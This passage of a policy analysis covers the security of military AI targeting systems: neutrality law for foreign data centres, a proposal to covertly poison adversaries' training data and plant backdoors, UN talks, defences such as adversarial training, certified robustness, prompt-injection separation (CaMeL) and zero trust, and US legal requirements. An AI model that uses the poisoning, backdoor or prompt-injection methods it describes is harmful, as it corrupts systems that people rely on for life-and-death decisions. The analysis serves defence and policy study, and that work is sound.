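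A neutral state also has to treat both sides equally. Italy and the Netherlands say it may not give one belligerent access to its computer systems and refuse the other. This could be difficult in practice, because a cloud company may already serve one army and be banned from dealing with its enemy.

The host may not know what its data centres are used for. Austria limits the duty to activities that a neutral state knows about or should know about, since constant monitoring could violate people's rights. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until the company cut off the unit responsible in 2025. The case shows that a country can host military data without taking part in a war, although it is debatable whether the law of neutrality applied, since it covers only wars between states.

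If a neutral state cannot or will not stop a violation, the other belligerent may be entitled to act against the infrastructure. It would normally have to ask that state to intervene first. Any use of force would also have to comply with the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The case for acting is strongest when the enemy is launching cyberattacks from the neutral country, and weaker when a server there only stores files or ranks targets.

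The law of neutrality probably does not settle the Gulf case. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Iran started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when it struck targets there that were not American bases. Before those strikes, the two countries' status was less clear because they host US forces. Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, writes that it is hard to explain under international law what such hosts may allow and what the enemies of the forces they host may strike. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) argues that a Gulf state that had genuinely cut its military ties and kept to its neutral duties could use force in self-defence if Iran attacked it.

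Cyberattacks can also harm a neutral country by accident. France and Switzerland say that belligerents must not damage its networks. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, suggests that states would probably tolerate trivial effects. The Viasat hack's effect on a German company's wind turbines seems more than trivial.

### Harmful operations from a state's territory in peacetime

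Neutrality applies only during a war. In peacetime, states have a more general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

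In 2015, a UN group of government experts recommended a similar rule for cyberspace, but as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider the duty binding in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt that it has become customary law for cyber operations.

The dispute matters when hackers attack a defence ministry through a rented server abroad. If the duty is binding and the ministry reports the server, the host country must take reasonable steps to stop the attack, though it does not have to guarantee that no such attack will happen. If it refuses to act, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If the norm is only voluntary, a refusal is unfriendly but legal, and the victim has fewer ways to respond.

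### A proposal to poison adversaries' AI

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes in the Lieber Institute's article on data poisoning that the United States secretly corrupt the data from which adversaries' military AI learns. The United States would do this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. In a covert action, the government hides its role in an operation abroad, and the president must formally approve the operation and notify Congress.

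The work could start in peacetime, before the target system is in service. Conti thinks an engineer working inside the adversary's programme would have the best chance of success but also the highest risk. He suggests that planners follow the rules of armed conflict as a matter of policy even when they do not legally apply, for example by avoiding civilian systems and designing any backdoor to work only in clearly defined military situations.

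The proposal faces several legal objections:

- Presidential approval makes an operation lawful only under American law. Many states consider it a violation of their sovereignty to alter data on computers in their territory without consent, although Britain denies that a separate rule of this kind exists.
- Conti relies partly on a Pentagon manual that covers intelligence activities. He admits that it does not define specific cyber techniques, and permission to study a foreign system is thin support for sabotaging one.
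- A poisoned model could mistake a bus for a tank. If planners could foresee deaths, the operation might be an attack even on the narrow definition, and they would have to weigh those deaths years in advance.
- An attacker must call off an attack that becomes unlawful, but nobody can easily recall poisoned data once a model has learned from it.

The sovereignty objection is strongest when agents break into a foreign laboratory. It is weaker if the United States publishes false images on its own servers and waits for an adversary to collect them, but civilian developers might collect them too. During a war, this kind of deception is easier to defend because deceiving an enemy's armed forces is generally lawful.

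Conti acknowledges that if a corrupted system killed civilians, the adversary could blame Washington, and the operation could weaken trust in AI worldwide. He also concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable to retaliation because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. This seems a serious weakness, since a state that poisons its rivals' data in peacetime is poorly placed to complain when they do the same.

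### The United Nations and military AI

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The request covers AI-DSS, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) counts 49 submissions, 31 from member states. An earlier request for views on autonomous weapons drew responses from 73 states.

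The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), has little on security. Its list of 12 technological risks, which comes from concerns states raised rather than from an investigation, includes "vulnerability to cyberattacks and data poisoning" and "excessive reliance on external providers". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states set up a dedicated process on military AI.

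In December 2025, the General Assembly took a small step in that direction with resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Israel, whose AI targeting systems are the best documented, voted against the resolution, as did Russia, North Korea and Burundi.

Neither resolution obliges any state to secure its military AI. The UN Charter, customary law and the treaties a state has joined are binding, but the rules on attacks and neutrality were written long before model poisoning was possible. A permanent UN forum on cybersecurity began work in 2026 and can consider new binding obligations. Liivoja thinks major treaty reform is unrealistic for now, and expects the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and states' published positions. At the end of 2025, 157 of the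 UN's 193 members had not published a position of their own.

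## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No treaty obliges armed forces to secure their AI, so protection depends on what each of them builds, buys and rehearses. Most defences stop only some attacks, and almost all reduce accuracy, speed or independence, or cost money. Armed forces rarely publish tests of their own defences, so nearly all the measured results come from civilian research.

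### Signed data and independent sensors

Developers can keep a record, called provenance, of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. This usually relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to the holder of a secret key, so a data centre can check that an image is exactly what the ground station sent.

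*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows how attackers can exploit datasets that lack such checks. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which developers later download the pictures. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01% of the images in a set of 400 million, or about 40,000 pictures. If the list had included a hash of each image, developers could have discarded the replacements, but they would also have discarded genuine pictures that a website had resized. Strict checking therefore leaves less data to train on.

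A signature proves where an image came from, but the image can still mislead. If the enemy marks a lorry to fool the system, a drone's photograph of it will carry a valid signature. Provenance records also can't stop an insider from adding a wrong label, but they make the damage easier to repair. If a labelling contractor turns out to be dishonest, developers can find every image it handled and retrain the model without them.

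Comparing independent sensors can expose false data that arrives with a valid signature. How well this works depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a camera finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, while a radar finds 80% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, a scan of 1,000 objects that include 50 real targets gives these results:

| The software lists an object if | Real targets listed | Other objects listed | To hide a vehicle, the enemy must fool | To create a false target, the enemy must fool |
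|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sensors report it | 36 | about 5 | either sensor | both sensors |
| at least one sensor reports it | 49 | about 138 | both sensors | either sensor |

Neither rule protects against both hidden vehicles and decoys. With three sensors and a majority vote, the enemy has to fool two sensors to hide a vehicle or pass off a decoy, but all three have to observe the same place at about the same time.

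### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion attacks by including them in its lessons. For each training image, the developers look for the small change that most increases the loss, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

choose *w* to minimise Σ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ, *w*), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Madry and colleagues measured the effect in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), using small photographs in ten categories. Their attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

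| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points. It also needed about eight times as much computing, because the search for each harmful change took seven extra steps. By 2024, researchers using larger models and much more data had raised accuracy under this kind of attack to about 74%, but about a quarter of the images were still misclassified.

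The model learns to resist only the kinds of change it was trained on. Training against faint noise does little against a printed patch or an unfamiliar vehicle, and it does not remove a backdoor. The same method can work against ordinary concealment, though, as TNO showed by training on pictures with artificial camouflage.

A certificate is a stronger kind of protection. It guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular image, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced a widely used version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They make many copies of an image, add random noise to each one and take the most common label. If the model gives that label to a share *p* of the noisy copies, an attacker can't change the result with any alteration smaller than

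*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share *p* into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where colour values run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

That is too small for the certificate to cover even one black pixel turned white. Such a change raises the pixel's red, green and blue values by 1 each, which is an alteration of √3, or about 1.73. A patch 36 pixels wide has almost 1,300 pixels. The certificate does cover faint noise across the whole picture, but an enemy who can add that noise already has access to the image file.

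Certificates also reduce accuracy and require a lot of computation. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues' model correctly labelled 57% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without the defence. The defended model gave the right label with a guaranteed radius of 1 for only 37% of the photographs, and each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies.

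Other certificates deal with patches directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers one part of the image after another with a blank mask and records the model's label each time. If the patch is small enough, at least one mask hides it completely, and a second round of masking resolves disagreements between the labels. It labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. For 62.1% of all the photographs, it guaranteed the correct label against any square patch covering up to 2% of the image.

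This is much closer to what an army needs, but the method labels one object per picture, while an overhead detector has to find many small ones. The patches are also larger relative to the object. A 1.2 by 0.8 metre sheet, like those in the outdoor trial on real cars, covers about 12% of the top of a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres.

### From GARD to SABER

In 2019, DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that funded theory, defences and free tools for testing them. The tools included Armory, software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so that researchers can compare them, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

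Its successor, SABER, will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled vehicles in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can inspect the model. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is particularly interested in how an adversary might combine several methods. Combinations could matter because an adversarial patch that fails alone might work on a camera that jamming has already forced to a lower resolution.

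The programme lasts 24 months. AFCEA, a military communications association, describes four months of planning, then nine months with four exercises. The exercises set baselines for attackers and defenders and include repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. The software company Kitware (2026) won a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so some of the work may continue into 2028.

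DARPA has published SABER's aims and schedule but apparently no test results. DARPA's *SABER* states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Even good results would answer only part of the question for an AI-DSS, because SABER tests autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, not software that ranks targets for a commander. DARPA (2025) told a potential bidder that language models were not in scope.

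### Separating orders from documents

Many defences for language models try to recognise hostile instructions or train the model to ignore them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A filter that stops known attacks is still useful against careless attackers, but its test results are a poor guide to how it would perform against an intelligence service.

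A different approach accepts that some instructions will fool the model and limits what the model can then do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL that divides the work:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts details such as a date or an address.
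3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where every detail came from and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending an internal file to an address found in an outsider's email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI assistants, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the rules about forbidden combinations, and if those rules interrupt staff too often, staff will get used to clicking "approve".

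The separation protects actions much better than it protects facts. If someone plants a false report that a bridge is closed, the second model will accurately extract that claim without breaking any rule. Software can lower this risk by showing the source beside each claim and requiring two independent sources. It has to count origins rather than pages, because 150 websites that copy one another amount to one source. This requirement means the software will sometimes hold back a true report that only one person was in a position to make.

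### Verifying users and finding intruders

A "zero trust" network checks every request, even one from inside the network. It verifies who the user is, whether the device is secure and whether the user may see the requested data. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy calls for a basic level of zero trust across the department by the end of September 2027.

Strong evidence supports some parts of this approach. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), a Microsoft study, found that requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, cut the risk of a stolen account by 99.2%, and by 98.6% even when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells such products, but attackers' behaviour also suggests that a second proof helps. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial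 AI services in February 2026 to attack many organisations. The attacker used old stolen passwords to get into devices that did not require a second proof.

Identity checks can limit how much one stolen account reveals, but they don't stop an intruder who exploits a software flaw in the control plane, as one source says happened in the Cloud One breach. They also wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot opened only files that its user was allowed to see. In the field, identity checks can also make access depend on a network connection. If a tablet has to check permission with a distant server, a jammed link locks out its rightful user. Storing the permission on the tablet for a day reduces that risk, but a captured tablet would then keep its access until the permission expires.

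Fast detection limits the damage from intrusions that get past other defences. In the cases the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, it reported that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days. The Cloud One hackers may have had access for seven months or more. In the earlier example of the altered database, six months of access meant more than 3,300 hours of checking. If intruders altered the database at the same rate for 11 days, checking it would take roughly 200 hours.

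AI can help defenders by scanning network traffic and source code faster than people can, according to GAO. But someone has to investigate every alert, and most alerts will be false because intrusions are rare.

### Ukraine's clouds and Estonia's data embassy

A defence ministry also has to decide whether to keep its computers at home, where an enemy could attack them in a war, or abroad, where another government and usually a foreign company could interfere with them.

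In 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed the state to store data in the cloud, and ministries and companies moved their records to commercial clouds inside and outside the country as Russia seized and attacked Ukrainian data centres. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine's digital minister credited the move with keeping government services running. In February 2023, the government also allowed the Defence Ministry to host Delta's cloud components abroad.

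Several Ukrainian ministries moved to Microsoft's cloud, which made them dependent on the company. By May 2022, Microsoft put the value of its technical support for Ukraine at more than $100 million. Few countries can count on that much free help, and a company can stop providing it.

Jarnecki writes that data held outside Ukraine is not vulnerable to physical attack, though hackers can still target it. Iran's drone attacks have since shown that physical safety depends on the host country. Ukrainian data may be safe in Poland or Ireland because Russia does not want to bomb those countries, not because the buildings there are harder to hit.

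Estonia already keeps copies of critical databases and registries abroad in peacetime, under an agreement with Luxembourg. They are stored there in a "data embassy", a facility that Estonia controls and that has protections similar to a diplomatic mission's. An official who helped create it told Jarnecki that a government in exile could use the copies, together with digital identity cards and online voting, to function for about five years.

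The data embassy mainly keeps records safe. According to Jarnecki, it doesn't run live services and won't take over automatically if Estonia's own data centres fail. A similar store could preserve a military's archive of labelled drone footage, but commanders would need computers, current data and a working link before they could use an AI-DSS again. Estonia changed its rules in 2024 to make more use of public clouds abroad. One former official said that 99% of government digital services were under consideration for these clouds, although laws and attitudes would have to change further first.

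### Sovereign clouds and NATO's choices

A sovereign cloud, which is under national or regional control, reduces the power of foreign companies and courts over the data, but the government gives up some of the capacity and geographical spread that a global provider can offer. Jarnecki notes that neither the EU nor NATO has a single definition of the term. One product may guarantee only that data stays in the country, while another may also require local staff and ownership.

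Full independence is hard to buy because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure. In 2022, Amazon and Microsoft had 70–80% of the British market for basic cloud services. Jarnecki thinks governments often overstate the danger from the US CLOUD Act and from technical difficulties in changing provider, and should worry more about dependence and geopolitics. Amazon Web Services supported the study, although Jarnecki conducted the research independently. The distinction between legal and geopolitical risk seems less reassuring for armed forces than for other users, because a geopolitical dispute could take the form of a hostile legal order.

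As a compromise, NATO's technology agency signed a contract with Google in November 2025 for a cloud that runs on computers isolated from the internet and from Google's public cloud. NATO's training and analysis centre in Poland will use it for sensitive work. Google can't simply switch the system off remotely, but NATO will still need the company's updates, spare parts and engineers.

### An exercise in shared clouds

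RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* describes an exercise that tested these choices in September 2025. Thirteen people from governments and industry, including several large American cloud companies, met in London for four hours. They formed groups that each represented four allied countries facing invasion by a larger neighbour, "Moskva". Three of the countries had moved partly to the cloud, and the fourth kept everything on its own premises. The biggest cloud providers belonged to another state, the "Federation".

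At first, most groups treated the fourth country as an obstacle and planned largely without it. Then the organisers announced large outages at the cloud providers, caused by both attacks and configuration mistakes. The groups brought the fourth country back into their plans because its old-fashioned servers were now a safe place for everyone's data.

In the second session, Moskva invaded. The Federation stayed neutral, and the organisers warned that the Federation could block particular uses of its companies' clouds, such as choosing targets for long-range strikes. One group relied on small data centres it had dispersed before the war and tried to negotiate with the cloud companies to keep its most important services. Another sent liaison officers to each ally and linked the countries' login systems, but let each country manage its own users. As attacks on infrastructure and shared logins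 increased, groups began to consider analogue radio.

Participants said afterwards that they should have negotiated with the cloud companies and the Federation before the crisis. Most were engineers and architects, but they spent most of their time on politics because they couldn't settle technical details until they knew which data each country was willing to share. Some called arguments about sovereignty and secrecy "luxur[ies] of peacetime".

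The exercise is useful for finding problems but can't show which plan was best. RUSI gave the groups no measure of success, and everyone faced the same invasion at the same time, which made agreement easier than it would be in NATO. The scenario covered office-type systems rather than combat software. Microsoft paid for the event, but the most interesting finding goes against Microsoft's commercial interest. A mixture of hosting arrangements makes cooperation harder, but it also makes a single attack less likely to stop everyone.

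### Working without the cloud

One group in the exercise used a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternative, a contingency and an emergency way to do the same job. For an AI-DSS, the plan might look like this:

- Primary: the full system in a commercial cloud
- Alternative: a copy in another country or a military data centre
- Contingency: a smaller model on a computer at headquarters, with the last data it received
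- Emergency: radios, paper maps and a staff that works by hand

Each level has to avoid the dependencies of the one above, such as a shared login service.

Small models make the third level practical. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressing it to half a byte per weight loses some quality but shrinks it to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A model with 400 billion weights would need 200 gigabytes even after the same compression. The small model will make more mistakes than the large one, its data will go out of date, and the enemy may capture its weights along with the headquarters. It may also miss security updates while it is offline.

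The fourth level depends on skills that people lose if they don't practise. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because officials feared that hackers could disable GPS. A targeting staff of 20 that practises working by hand for one day a month spends 240 working days a year on it, about as much as one full-time member of staff works.

Practice won't make up for the capacity lost when staff stop using the software, so a realistic plan has to set out which decisions they will keep making, such as when to warn of incoming missiles, and which they will postpone. Staff also need advance permission to switch to manual work. Otherwise an officer who suspects tampering has to choose between continuing to use software that may have been tampered with and taking the blame for turning it off.

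### What American law requires

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets the main security requirements for American military AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires a department-wide security policy. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring, and provide for training staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI.

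AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) contains a second order, for a framework that contractors will have to follow. The framework covers insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and its strictest rules must protect the most capable systems about as well as the government protects its national security systems. Neither section names evasion attacks, such as patches and camouflage, but both are broad enough to include them. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a third provision, Section 1533, which creates a team to set standards for assessing AI models.

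| Requirement | Deadline | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (Section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No confirmation that the Pentagon has issued it |
| Report to Congress on current practices and gaps (Section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No confirmation that Congress has received it |
| Security framework for AI contractors (Section 1513) | None, but a progress update was due by 16 June 2026 | The certification scheme it should build on is under review |
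| Team and framework for assessing AI models (Section 1533) | June 2026 for the team, June 2027 for the framework | The framework is not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met its deadlines without saying so publicly, because it can send a report to congressional committees without publishing it. However, contractors can't follow a policy until they have seen it.

Congress told the Pentagon to build the contractor framework, as far as possible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. But in July 2026, the Pentagon halted the scheme's next phase, which would have required outside assessors to certify companies (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). Companies can still assess themselves. More than three months later, a task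 force was still proposing short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

Outside certification is expensive, especially for small suppliers, and it can be a weak check when the company pays its own assessor. Self-assessment is cheaper, but it relies on companies to report their own failings. *CMMC for AI?*, by Crowell, a law firm that advises contractors, notes that the original scheme took effect years after Congress first called for it in the fiscal 2020 act. The AI version could be just as slow. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

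The department's priorities favour speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, describes a January strategy that calls for an "AI first" fighting force and faster deployment. The Pentagon had 378 AI projects in February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had then filled only three of its ten posts. That is one person for every 126 projects. The office's job is wider than cybersecurity, but it includes the testing and monitoring that would help a military notice when a model had started to fail.

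Training may be moving faster. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senior official in November described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in preparing cybersecurity staff. But Section 1512 calls for training in recognising attacks on AI, which is different from learning to use it.

Programme managers can follow existing detailed advice without waiting for the new rules. In May 2025, the National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording the origin of data, checking hashes, signing every approved change and running AI on zero-trust systems. These are sensible measures against tampering, but they are guidance, so suppliers don't have to adopt them unless a contract requires it.

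Congress is considering further measures. A House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would set up a trial of software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate proposal covering companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours and serious weaknesses within seven days, disclose who has access to the weights, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still correct.

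Such a rule would give the Pentagon information about its suppliers that it currently lacks. But the 72 hours begin when the company discovers the theft, so a supplier that took seven months to notice an intruder could still report it on time.
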